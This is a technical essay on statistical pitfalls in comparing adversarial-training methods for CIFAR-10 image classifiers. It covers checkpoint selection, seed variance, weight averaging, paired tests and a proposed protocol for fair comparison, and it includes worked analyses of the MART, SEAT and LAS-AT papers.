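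Validation images can be used to find the peak without using the test set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and chose the checkpoint that was most robust on them. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best there. An accuracy measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. However, all checkpoints are tested on the same images, so the differences between them are measured more precisely, and the decline after the peak is large enough to see.

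The attack used to choose the checkpoint also matters. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the last checkpoint was the best for every method under the one-step attack FGSM, while the checkpoint right after the first cut in the learning rate was the best under PGD and CW. A team that chose by FGSM would therefore have kept the overfitted networks.

Choosing the checkpoint by AutoAttack would match the metric that most papers now report, but it takes far more computation. For every image that survives, AutoAttack's two versions of APGD alone take 1,000 gradient steps, a hundred times as many as PGD-10. Even PGD-10 added almost a fifth to the training time in the *robust overfitting* log, where each pass took about 279 seconds for training and 52 for testing. A practical compromise is to choose by PGD-10 and report AutoAttack, as Pang and colleagues do. This can select the wrong checkpoint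 if PGD increasingly overestimates a method's robustness as training continues.

### Why choosing on the test set raises the result

Suppose a team measures robust accuracy at many checkpoints on the same test set. The measured accuracy at checkpoint $t$ is

$$a_t=A_t+e_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the accuracy the network would have on an unlimited supply of similar images, under the same attack, and $e_t$ is the luck of the particular test images. The checkpoint with the highest $a_t$ is likely to have a positive $e_t$. Reporting that same $a_t$ as the result therefore overstates the network's accuracy on average. A separate validation set avoids this because good luck on the validation images does not carry over to the test images.

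The bias from choosing the checkpoint with the highest result grows with the number of checkpoints and with how much their measured accuracies vary by chance. If ten checkpoints are equally robust and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest result is on average $1.54\,\sigma$ too high. With 50 checkpoints, it is $2.25\,\sigma$ too high. Neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias because measurement errors they share don't affect which one is chosen.

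The *robust overfitting* log gives a rough idea of how much choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy biases the result. In the first twelve epochs after the learning-rate cut, test accuracy averaged 52.08% with no clear trend, and the highest value was 52.63%, 0.55 points above the average. The bias should be smaller than this difference, some of which was probably real because the weights changed between epochs. Rice, Wong and Kolter lost 0.2 points when they chose the checkpoint with a validation set instead, which also suggests a small bias, although this is a single comparison.

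A network's robustness can also really change from one pass to the next. Of two methods with the same average robust accuracy, the one that varies more between passes will usually have the higher peak. In an extreme case, Rice and colleagues trained a network with 500,000 additional unlabelled images. Over the last five passes, its robust accuracy averaged 52.9% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, and its best checkpoint reached 59.8%. Sampling error on a 10,000-image test set is far too small to explain that gap, so the best checkpoint really was more robust. But comparing methods by their peaks favours those that are less stable or have more checkpoints to choose from. Reporting the average over several late passes alongside the chosen checkpoint's accuracy would reveal the instability.

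### Which rule did each paper use?

Wang and colleagues used the test set to choose the checkpoints for the "best" results in the MART paper. They report the highest robustness that any checkpoint reached against each attack separately, so MART's "best" figures under FGSM and PGD come from two different networks.

Some of these figures reappear in the main table of the LAS-AT paper, where Jia and colleagues list MART at 58.56% under PGD-20 and 54.58% under C&W. These are the best results that Wang and colleagues had published, so the table compares LAS-AWP with MART at its peak.

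Jia and colleagues do not state in the main text how they chose the checkpoint for LAS. They say that they use the same training settings, including the data splits, as the methods they build on, and they call their baseline "early stopping PGD-AT". Their ResNet-18 baseline's accuracy of 53.15% under PGD-10 is consistent with early stopping, since it is close to the 53.58% that Pang and colleagues report for a best checkpoint. If they chose the LAS checkpoint by the same rule as the baseline's, the choice of checkpoint does not explain LAS's gain of 1.89 points under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10.

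It is unclear whether SEAT's 51.30% under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 comes from a best or a last checkpoint. Wang and Wang mention no validation set. In the main text, they say that the results for different learning-rate schedules come from the best checkpoints, but in the appendix they introduce the table of these results as "final results". One row of that table is identical to SEAT's headline result on ResNet-18.

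The baseline in the SEAT paper looks like a last checkpoint. Plain adversarial training on WRN-32-10 has 49.01% accuracy under PGD-20, close to the 49.31% that Wang and colleagues report for the last checkpoint of a WRN-34-10 and well below their best of 52.68%. The ResNet-18 baseline has 48.29%, similar to the accuracy at the end of the *robust overfitting* log. Its clean accuracy of 84.32% is also higher than the 82.52% of Pang and colleagues' best checkpoint, as one would expect late in training. Differences in recipe could produce the same pattern. But if the baseline did overfit, stopping it early would have reduced SEAT's gains of 6.93 and 7.50 points, whichever checkpoint SEAT used.

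### Stopping the attack early

Early stopping can also refer to the attacks made during training. Plain adversarial training normally runs all ten PGD steps, even if the network already misclassifies the image after two. FAT allows only a small number of steps after the first misclassification, and increases that number as training continues. This makes the adversarial training images weaker, but training may last just as long.

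Pang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18. The first column lists the epochs at which they allowed the attack one more step after a misclassification. Accuracies are in percent.

| Extra step added at | Clean | PGD-10 | AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack throughout | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |

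In the first variant, clean accuracy rose by 4.00 points and accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.91. This drop in robustness is easy to miss with a weak test such as PGD-10, under which no variant lost more than 0.93 points. By contrast, stopping training early greatly improves robustness and slightly lowers clean accuracy. If a paper mentions "early stopping" without saying which kind, readers can't interpret its clean or robust accuracy.

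### How much does weight averaging add?

Weight averaging replaces a single checkpoint with an average of many, which smooths out fluctuations between passes. It does not necessarily prevent robust overfitting, because older weights count for less as training continues. With $\tau=0.999$ and batches of 128, weights from more than ten passes ago make up only about 2% of the average. If training continues long enough after a cut in the learning rate, almost all of the average comes from the period when robust accuracy is falling.

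Wang and Wang observed such a deterioration when the learning rate fell in sudden steps. The table compares SEAT trained this way with its headline version, in which the learning rate falls gradually in linear segments. Accuracies are in percent.

| Version | ResNet-18, PGD-20 | ResNet-18, AA | WRN-32-10, PGD-20 | WRN-32-10, AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 48.29 | 44.37 | 49.01 | 48.17 |
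| Averaging, sudden steps | 54.58 | 45.85 | 55.68 | 49.96 |
| Averaging, gradual decrease | 56.02 | 51.30 | 59.84 | 55.67 |

With sudden steps, averaging added 1.48 points under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 and 1.79 on WRN-32-10. The gradual schedule added another 5.45 and 5.71. Most of this extra gain disappears under PGD-20, where averaging with sudden steps already provides 6.29 of the total 7.73 points gained on ResNet-18.

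Other gradual schedules also worked well on ResNet-18. A cosine schedule gave 50.48% under AutoAttack, and a cyclic one, which raises the learning rate before lowering it, gave 51.44%, slightly more than the main version. Adding a warm-up, a slow rise at the start, gave only 45.82%. The averaged networks' accuracy still peaked and then fell under all these schedules, but it peaked later and fell more slowly with the linear and cosine ones.

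Wang and Wang attribute the deterioration to the similarity of late checkpoints. Once the learning rate is very low, the weights hardly move, so averaging combines nearly identical networks and gains little. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* reports the same deterioration but attributes it to robust overfitting in the individual networks. The schedule experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because lowering the learning rate gradually delays both the loss of variety and the overfitting. Overfitting probably plays some part, since similarity alone would make averaging useless but not harmful.

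It is unclear how much of SEAT's total gain comes from averaging. Wang and Wang plot PGD-20 accuracy without averaging for each schedule, but their tables give no AutoAttack result for plain adversarial training with the gradual schedule. The early-stopped baselines of Pang and colleagues allow a rough check. SEAT's 51.30% on ResNet-18 is 2.79 points above their 48.51%, and its 55.67% on WRN-32-10 is 3.48 points above their 52.19% on WRN-34-10. With SEAT's lower accuracies under APGD-T, these leads shrink to 2.37 and 2.87 points. The recipes differ, so not all of this is due to averaging. Gowal and colleagues compared averaged and unaveraged weights within one study and found a gain of at most 1.51 points on WRN-28-10 without extra data. A gain of roughly 1.5 to 3 points over a well-chosen checkpoint therefore seems more realistic than seven.

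The best learning-rate schedule also depends on whether the team averages model weights. For single checkpoints, Rice and colleagues found that sudden cuts in the learning rate produced a higher peak robust accuracy than any of the smoother schedules they tried. Using the same schedule with and without averaging would put one method at a disadvantage, so a fair comparison uses the best schedule for each and the same rule for choosing the checkpoint.

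### Does SEAT beat an ordinary moving average?

The published results in the SEAT paper don't settle this, because Wang and Wang did not tune the ordinary moving average. The appendix calls the deteriorated version "vanilla EMA" (exponential moving average), and it differs from SEAT mainly in its learning-rate schedule. SEAT also adds a rule that quickly discards the earliest weights, but this had only a minor effect when Wang and Wang varied its length. Averaging once per pass instead of after every step also gave nearly the same peak.

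The closest thing to a separate competing method combines weight averaging with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. It reached 47.38% under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 and 54.10% on WRN-32-10. SEAT with CutMix reached 49.10% and 56.03%, leads of 1.72 and 1.93 points. But Wang and Wang lacked the computing power for the competing method's original recipe, so they cut its training from 400 passes through the data to 120 and its batches from 512 images to 128. With tuning, it might close the gap. Giving an ordinary moving average SEAT's gradual schedule would make the two methods almost the same, so any remaining difference would have to come from how they treat the earliest weights.

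## How large a difference can chance alone produce?

Two networks trained with identical code can easily differ by half a percentage point in robust accuracy, and occasionally by a full point. Any published figure depends partly on random choices in training and in the attack, and on which images happen to be in the test set. The table gives the standard deviation from each source. About 95% of results lie within two standard deviations of the average.

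| Source of chance | Case | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | WRN-28-10, no extra data, two recipes | 0.23 and 0.39 |
| Training seed | WRN-28-10, 500,000 extra images | 0.25 |
| Attack seed | AutoAttack on one WRN-28-10 | 0.016 |
| Test images | 10,000 images, accuracy of 55% | 0.50 |
| Test images | 2,500 images, accuracy of 55% | 1.0 |

### Training seeds

The training seed determines the initial weights, the order of the images, the random crops and flips, and the starting points of the training attacks. Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10 ten times with TRADES and weight averaging, without generated images, and reported a robust accuracy of 54.44 ± 0.39%. Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network ten times with plain adversarial training and reported 50.80 ± 0.23% on CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41 ± 0.25% with 500,000 extra images.

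Neither paper defines the ± sign, but it most likely means the standard deviation, since the 2021 paper cites its figure as evidence of "a relatively low variance". If it meant the standard error of the ten-run average, the standard deviation would be √10 times as large, or 1.23 points. Even if 0.39 is the standard deviation, it is a rough estimate from only ten runs, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.71.

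The gap between two single runs varies more than either run does, because it includes the random variation of both. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.39 points, the gap has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.39 = 0.55 points. Two runs of the same method would differ by more than half a point about 36% of the time and by more than a full point about 7% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points per run, these figures fall to 12% and 0.2%.

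Clean accuracy can vary more than robust accuracy. In the 2020 runs without extra data, it was 84.85 ± 1.20%, a spread five times as large. LAS-AWP's 2.17-point lead over AWP in clean accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### Does a lucky seed produce a better network?

A network that scores above average may really be better, or it may only suit the particular test images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, distinguished these two explanations for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, using 60,000 runs that differed only in their seed. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half averaged only 0.02 points higher than the remaining runs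 on the second. Choosing the best-scoring seed would therefore have raised the published accuracy but done little to improve the network.

*Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found a similar spread in a smaller ordinary network. Over 500 seeds, accuracies around 90.5% were about as common as those around 91.0%.

Jordan explains the spread by treating each test image as a separate coin flip. Let $q_i$ be the share of training runs that get image $i$ wrong. If a mistake on one image says nothing about mistakes on the others, the variance of accuracy over seeds is

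$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i(1-q_i).$$

The spread comes only from images that some runs get right and others get wrong. For the 60,000 runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

Jordan did not test adversarial training, and the formula can't explain all of the variation between adversarially trained networks. For a given average accuracy, the formula gives the largest standard deviation when every image has the same $q_i$. At a clean accuracy of 84.85%, that maximum is 0.36 points, far below the 1.20 that Gowal and colleagues measured. Some of their networks must therefore have been truly better than others on unaltered images. Early stopping is a plausible cause, because it selects the checkpoint by robust accuracy and can end two runs at quite different stages. Jordan also found real differences between ordinary networks after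 only four passes of training, when the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points and the formula predicted 0.22.

The robust accuracies are harder to interpret. Under the coin-flip model, a standard deviation of 0.23 means that two runs have different outcomes on about 11% of the test images. A standard deviation of 0.39 would require different outcomes on about 30%. That seems high for two runs of one recipe, so part of the larger spread probably reflects real differences in robustness.

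Certified accuracy can vary widely between seeds. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks to recognise handwritten digits, stopping each at a clean accuracy of about 99.4%. A verifier then tried to prove robustness for 100 images per network. At one radius, certified accuracy averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Networks with a high certified accuracy on 50 of the images nearly always had a high one on the other 50, so a seed's advantage carried over between images. But Le and Cao describe training with ordinary cross-entropy and no step that aims at robustness, so nothing pushed the networks towards a similar certified accuracy. The spread should be smaller for methods that train for robustness directly.

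### The attack's own seed

To measure the effect of AutoAttack's random choices, Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on each of four networks, covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest standard deviation in robust accuracy was 0.018 percentage points. For the CIFAR-10 network with the usual threat model, it was 0.016 points, or between one and two test images. The variation is probably small because AutoAttack makes many attempts on each image, so if one fails because of an unlucky start, another usually succeeds.

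The AWP and LAS-AT papers give accuracies of 54.04% and 53.90% for what appears to be the same saved AWP network. This gap of 0.14 points is too large to be explained by AutoAttack's random seed, since it is about six times the difference that two seeds would typically produce. The teams probably used different versions of the attack, or different networks after all.

Other attacks can depend more on chance. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) tested eleven classifiers with an attack that uses only a network's output scores, and ran it with three random seeds. Across seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was up to 1.2 points for a single classifier and up to 0.3 points for the average over all eleven.

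A team can justifiably repeat an attack on a model and report the lowest accuracy, because that is the tightest upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. This reasoning does not justify training several models and reporting only the highest accuracy.

### The finite test set and paired comparison

The full test set is itself only a sample of the images that a network might meet. With $R$ now the accuracy on all such images and $n$ the number tested, the standard error given earlier loses its correction for a limited pool and becomes

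$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 55%, the standard error is 0.50 points with 10,000 images. With 2,500 images, the number Wang used, it is 1.0 points, compared with the earlier 0.86.

When two networks are tested on the same easy and difficult images, much of the luck cancels out of the gap between their accuracies. Applying the formula above to each network and combining the results ignores this, and so overstates the standard error of the gap. It gives √2 × 0.50 = 0.70 points, so a lead would have to reach about 1.4 points to stand out from chance.

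A paired comparison uses only the images on which the outcomes differ. Suppose network A withstands the attack on $b$ images where B fails, and B withstands it on $c$ images where A fails. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

If the outcomes differ on 10% of the images, $b+c$ is 1,000 and the standard error is 0.32 points, less than half the unpaired figure. With $b=525$ and $c=475$, for example, A leads by 0.50 points, or 1.6 standard errors. Two equally robust networks would show a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. The lead would have to be about 0.62 points to reach the usual 5% threshold.

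The 10% is an assumption. If the outcomes differed on 5% of the images, the standard error would be 0.22 points, and if they differed on 20%, it would be 0.45. The unpaired figure of 0.70 corresponds to 49.5%, the share expected if the two networks' outcomes were independent across images. The true share cannot be determined from published accuracies, but anyone with both sets of weights can measure it by attacking both networks and recording the outcome for each image.

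### Two networks or two methods?

The paired standard error applies to two particular trained networks. Someone choosing which one to download can use it to judge whether A would probably still beat B on new images of the same kind. It doesn't show whether A's method is better, because another run of the same code might have produced a network that loses to B.

Variation over training seeds matters when comparing methods. With one run per method, the relevant standard deviation is the 0.55 points calculated above. Averaging several runs of each method reduces it, but testing on more images would not remove the real differences between runs.

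The two errors also overlap, so adding them as if they were independent would count some of the chance variation twice. Much of the paired standard error comes from the same borderline images that make two runs of one method disagree. Under the coin-flip model, if two runs differ on 10% of the images, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.32 points over training seeds, which is the same as the paired standard error.

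### Two gaps in the LAS-AT paper

Jia and colleagues base their claim to the best robustness without extra data on a comparison on WRN-70-16, where LAS-AWP reached 57.61% under AutoAttack and the network of Gowal and colleagues (2020) reached 57.20%. In the paper's main table, which uses WRN-34-10, LAS-AWP reached 55.52% and AWP 53.90%. The next table compares both gaps with the two errors, assuming that the standard deviation over seeds is 0.39 points and that the two networks in each comparison have different outcomes on 10% of the images.

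| Comparison | Gap (points) | Gap divided by 0.55, for methods | Gap divided by 0.32, for networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AWP and Gowal and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 0.41 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| LAS-AWP and AWP, WRN-34-10 | 1.62 | 2.9 | 5.1 |

The gap on WRN-70-16 is 41 images. Two equally good methods would produce a gap at least this large almost half the time, so the result does not show that either method is better. Even with the smaller seed spread of 0.23, the gap would be only 1.3 standard deviations. The result is also weak evidence about which of the two networks is better. A clear lead would not have isolated the effect of LAS, because the competing network used TRADES, weight averaging and a different activation function.

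Training seeds alone are unlikely to explain the gap on WRN-34-10. Equally good methods would differ this much a little under 2% of the time, even allowing for the standard deviation of 0.39 being estimated from only ten runs. This assumes that the spread measured on WRN-28-10 with another recipe applies here. If the true standard deviation were 0.71, near the top of the plausible range, the gap would be only 1.6 standard deviations.

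The other results in the paper make chance an even less likely explanation. Jia and colleagues added LAS to plain adversarial training, TRADES and AWP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all nine cases, by 0.75 to 2.96 points. If LAS had no effect and each comparison were a fair coin flip, nine gains out of nine would occur about once in 500 attempts.

However, a consistent difference in training recipe would also push all nine results in the same direction. The AWP baseline on CIFAR-10 seems to come from an earlier paper, so its training may have differed from that of LAS-AWP in more than the attack strategy. Repeating both runs with new seeds would measure such a difference more precisely but would not remove it.

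### The best of several attempts

Picking the best of several training runs inflates a result in the same way as picking the best of several checkpoints. With a standard deviation of 0.39 points, the best of five runs is on average 0.45 points above the true mean, and the best of 20 is 0.73 points above it. Trying different variants of a method has the same effect, even if each is trained only once, because each variant is another random draw. A team that tries 20 changes that have no real effect and compares the best with a baseline trained once should therefore expect an apparent gain of about 0.7 points.

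The LAS-AT paper contains a small example. Jia and colleagues tried five values for $k$, the interval between updates of the strategy network, and compared the resulting ResNet-18 networks on test images:

| $k$ | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 (%) | 53.71 | 53.89 | 53.53 | 54.29 | 53.85 |

They chose $k = 40$, which gave the highest accuracy and kept training time low. But accuracy neither rises nor falls steadily with $k$, and the five results have a standard deviation of 0.28 points, about what different seeds alone would produce. (This also makes it unlikely that the ± figures of Gowal and colleagues are standard errors, since accuracy would then vary far more between seeds.) The best result is 0.44 points above the average of the five, compared with an expected 0.33 for five runs that have the same standard deviation and differ only by chance.

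The same 54.29% appears in the test of LAS's three loss terms, with the same clean accuracy, so the row for all three terms is probably the selected run. The versions with fewer terms reached 53.88%, 53.98% and 53.89%, apparently in one run each. The full loss averages 53.85% over the five values of $k$, so by that measure the two additional terms bring no benefit under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack, the full loss scores 0.83 points higher than the first term alone, but Jia and colleagues give no AutoAttack results for the other values of $k$, so this difference can't be checked against an average.

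Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for each setting and kept the one that was more robust on 1,024 validation images. Always picking the network with the higher test accuracy would raise the reported accuracy by about 0.22 points on average. The real effect should be smaller, because 1,024 images are too few to reliably rank two networks a few tenths of a point apart. The 2021 paper reports an average test-set difference of −0.12 points between the two networks over ten such pairs, but does not specify which network's accuracy it subtracted from the other's.

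### How many papers repeat their training runs?

Le and Cao looked at eleven papers on certified robustness published from 2019 to 2026. None reported confidence intervals, although the largest improvements they claimed ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. Le and Cao argue that seed variation could exceed all of these gains. That claim is too strong, because they measured seed variation on other datasets and on networks that weren't trained for certification. But without repeated runs, the eleven papers provide no better estimate of seed variation.

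The survey does not cover adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where papers are inconsistent about repeating training runs and reporting the spread. Kanai and colleagues trained every method three times on WRN-34-10. Pang and colleagues averaged over several seeds only for TRADES. Gowal and colleagues (2020) repeated only plain adversarial training, so they report no spread for TRADES and MART. The main tables of the LAS-AT paper have no error bars.

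Some papers repeat their runs but don't report the results in a form that lets readers calculate a standard deviation. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, shorten adversarial training by starting with unaltered images and switching to attacked ones later. They repeated the experiment on WRN-28-10 with different seeds and found similar performance, but they show the results only as curves. On ResNet-50, their method was 0.1 points more accurate than the usual one under PGD-10 without early stopping, and 0.7 points less accurate with early stopping. These are single runs, so chance could explain the reversal.

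Training time is the obvious reason for single runs. Gupta and colleagues needed 14.7 hours on two graphics processors to train one WRN-28-10 in the usual way, so ten runs would have taken six days. Training time is a better reason for running WRN-70-16 only once than for doing so with ResNet-18, which they trained in 2.5 hours.

### Years of reusing one test set

Researchers have tested on the same 10,000 images for many years, and a method is more likely to be published if it does well on them. This could favour methods that happen to suit these images.

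Croce and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the broad ranking is sound. They ran AutoAttack on the networks in their collection using CIFAR-10.1, newer images gathered to resemble the original test set, and CINIC-10, which draws images from another source. Networks that were more robust on CIFAR-10 were generally more robust on both. This correlation should have been much weaker if years of selection had produced gains only on the original test images.

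A second kind of evidence comes from Gowal and colleagues (2020), who chose several training settings using CIFAR-10 results and then applied them unchanged to CIFAR-100. Without extra data, they reached 30.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the previous best was 18.95%. Settings that only suited the CIFAR-10 test images would not have helped on another dataset, although the CIFAR-100 record was easier to beat because there had been few earlier attempts.

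Neither result is strong evidence about small gaps. The correlation covers networks whose robust accuracies differ by tens of points, so it could remain strong even if many adjacent networks were ranked in the wrong order. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, too few to check a lead of half a point.

Suppose the 98 networks that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 were equally robust and any two of them had different outcomes on 10% of the images. By a rough calculation, each network's own share of the error would have a standard deviation of 0.22 points, and the luckiest network would appear about 0.56 points better than the average. The gap could be larger if papers report only the best of several attempts. An error of 0.56 points is too small to lift a weak method to the top of the leaderboard, but it is more than four times the 0.12 points that separate MART, LAS-AT and TRADES-AWP in places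 54 to 56.

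## What does a fair comparison require?

A fair comparison of two robust training methods uses the same network, data, tuning effort and attack for both, and repeats the training enough times to rule out chance. A gap of half a percentage point requires about ten runs per method. Few published comparisons do all this, and many measure something other than what their readers want to know.

### Three questions that need different designs

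Someone who wants to download the most robust network should compare released weights. The networks may differ in size, training data and recipe, because only the robustness of the final network matters. Each network should be tested with the strongest available attack, but none needs to be retrained. RobustBench compares networks this way, so its rankings cannot show that one training method is better than another.

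To find out whether a method helps under given conditions, a team has to retrain every candidate with the same recipe, changing only the method. Pan and Yao do this for fast adversarial training.

To find out which method can reach the highest robust accuracy, a team needs a third design, in which it tunes each method separately with equal effort. This design takes the most resources and is the least common.

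Many papers instead run each method with its inventors' code. *Generalist++* (2025) and *MEAT* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) both train every baseline from scratch this way. This compares each method together with the settings its inventors chose. Pang and colleagues warn that comparing released code or weights directly can make a good method look weak because of poor settings.

### For and against one fixed recipe

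With a fixed recipe, any systematic difference in results comes from the method. The recipe also needs only one set of runs per method, and other teams can repeat it exactly.

The main objection to a shared training recipe is that it favors methods similar to the one it was designed for. Pang and colleagues took their default settings from the work of Rice and colleagues on plain adversarial training, so methods that behave like plain adversarial training start with an advantage. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) found that robustness depends on a few settings in such a complex way that no single choice works well everywhere. For example, SEAT gained only 1.48 points on ResNet-18, instead of 6.93, when the learning rate fell in sudden steps as in the default recipe, so a comparison under that recipe would have understated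 its benefit.

A fixed training recipe is a sensible first stage, even though it may favor the method it was tuned for. A good recipe can suit more than one method, as the retrained TRADES networks showed, and the direction of the bias is usually known. If the recipe comes from the baseline, a new method that still wins has done so despite a likely disadvantage, while one that loses may only have needed other settings. A comparison with settings tuned for each method should follow when a promising method loses or the gap is small.

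Tuning can take a great deal of computation. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) used about 50,000 GPU hours to test 19,208 configurations of three networks. In their experiments, choosing separate settings for the ordinary and adversarial phases of training cut the error by up to 80% on unaltered images and 43% on attacked ones. They propose judging settings with a faster form of adversarial training, whose results correlated strongly with those of the slower methods. This shortcut needs some care on CIFAR-10, because Pang and colleagues found that weight decay matters less for fast methods than for TRADES.

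### What the published guidelines cover

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote the best-known guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), because other researchers had quickly shown that most proposed defences were evaluated incorrectly. Their main requirement is an adaptive attack, which is designed to break the specific defence being tested. Existing attacks and their default settings were developed against existing defences, so they may fail against a new defence even if it isn't robust. Researchers should therefore try as hard as they can to break their own defences.

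The guidelines also contain a checklist. Several items bear directly on comparisons:

- Doubling the number of attack steps should not break more images. If it does, the attack has not finished its search.
- An image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. Otherwise, one defence may win under one attack and lose under another, and no ranking follows.
- A paper should quote earlier defences at the lowest accuracy that any later attack has found, even if the original paper claimed more.
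- A paper that contradicts earlier results should explain why.

Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following them mechanically. Some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' defence, did not meet all of them.

Later work has turned parts of this advice into tools. Torp and colleagues describe AutoAttack's popularity as a response to the checklist, since it combines different attacks with fixed settings. However, a fixed set of attacks cannot be adapted to each defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents this adaptation for thirteen published defences. It examines each defence's paper and source code for possible weaknesses, then builds an attack for that defence to check whether the original evaluation was adequate.

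Comparing defences that all work to some degree requires rules for training as well as evaluation. The 2019 checklist does not cover training seeds, weight decay or the choice of checkpoint. It was written to catch defences that fail completely, and a difference of half a percentage point in robust accuracy does not matter for that purpose.

### A protocol

The following steps combine the advice on attacks with the sources of error measured in earlier sections.

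1. Use the same network, training images and radius for every method. Each of these can change the result by as much as a new method does.
2. Set aside some training images for validation, and give every method the same tuning budget on them. The budget should include the runs spent on a new method's own parameters. Otherwise, the method with more tuning has an advantage that looks like a better idea.
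3. Score the tuning runs with more than PGD on the cross-entropy, because a search over many settings can otherwise end up choosing those that mask gradients. Targeted APGD on 1,000 validation images takes at most 900,000 gradient calculations, less than two passes of ten-step adversarial training.
4. Choose every checkpoint by one rule, fixed in advance and applied to the validation images. Comparing one method's peak with another's final state measures overfitting as well as the method.
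5. Use weight averaging for all methods or for none, and preferably report both. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised plain adversarial training from 44.33% to 50.49% under AutoAttack.
6. After tuning, train the chosen settings again with several new seeds. The winning tuning run was probably lucky as well as good.
7. Run the full standard version of AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. Add an adaptive attack if AutoAttack gives a warning or the method changes the network itself.
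8. Treat each training run as one observation when comparing methods. To compare two particular networks, use the paired test on individual images.
9. Report clean accuracy, training time and memory, since a method can gain robustness at the expense of any of them.
10. Publish the code, the weights and the outcome for every test image. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that spent five times longer rebuilding published defences than attacking them. With the outcomes for each image, others can also run paired tests without repeating the attack.

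Pan and Yao's benchmark already meets many of these requirements. They train every method with three seeds, choose checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 validation images, and report time and memory. They do not tune the shared settings for each method, so their results compare the methods under a fixed recipe.

### MART, SEAT and LAS-AWP as a worked example

A direct comparison of these three would be hard to interpret because they change different parts of training and could be used together. It would be better to measure the effect of each change separately.

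SEAT makes this cheaper than it looks. Its average has no influence on training, so a single run of plain adversarial training produces both the baseline and the SEAT network. The same holds for every other method, and five kinds of training run therefore give ten networks to test:

| Training run | Tested without averaging | Tested with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | PGD-AT | SEAT |
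| MART's loss | MART | MART with averaging |
| AWP | AT-AWP | AT-AWP with averaging |
| LAS | LAS-PGD-AT | LAS-PGD-AT with averaging |
| LAS and AWP | LAS-AWP | LAS-AWP with averaging |

The main difficulty is the learning-rate schedule. Averaging works better when the rate decreases gradually, while single checkpoints work better with sudden cuts. The team could train everything under both schedules and use the validation images to choose one for each of the ten entries. This doubles the amount of training but avoids favouring either averaging or single checkpoints.

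### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the accuracy of each method varies between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the true gap between two methods is $\Delta$. The number of runs each method needs is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The table uses the two seed spreads that Gowal and colleagues measured without extra data. Its first row is the published gap between SEAT and LAS-AWP on wide networks.

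| True gap (points) | Runs per method, $\sigma=0.23$ | Runs per method, $\sigma=0.39$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 37 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 3 |

These numbers are minimums. The formula assumes that $\sigma$ is already known. Estimating it from the same runs adds about one run per method, and a single run gives no estimate. Comparing three methods with one another also creates three chances of a false alarm, so keeping the overall risk at 5% raises the number of runs needed from ten to 13.

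A small pilot study estimates $\sigma$ poorly. Pan and Yao's three runs of plain adversarial training with averaging have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but with so few runs the true value could be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.94.

The design is practical on ResNet-18. Jia and colleagues needed 261 minutes for plain adversarial training and 365 for LAS. If AWP adds 8% and MART takes about as long as the baseline, all five training runs take about 26 hours per seed. Ten seeds take 11 days, or 22 with both schedules. Wide networks take much longer to train, so three runs each would be more realistic, which is enough to detect gaps of about one point. Settling the 0.15-point gap between SEAT and LAS-AWP would take an unreasonable amount of compute.

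### Separating LAS from AWP

Jia and colleagues published enough results to separate the effects of the two parts of LAS-AWP. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies on WRN-34-10 in percent and the gains in percentage points.

| | Without AWP | With AWP | Gain from AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without LAS | 51.69 | 53.90 | 2.21 |
| With LAS | 53.58 | 55.52 | 1.94 |
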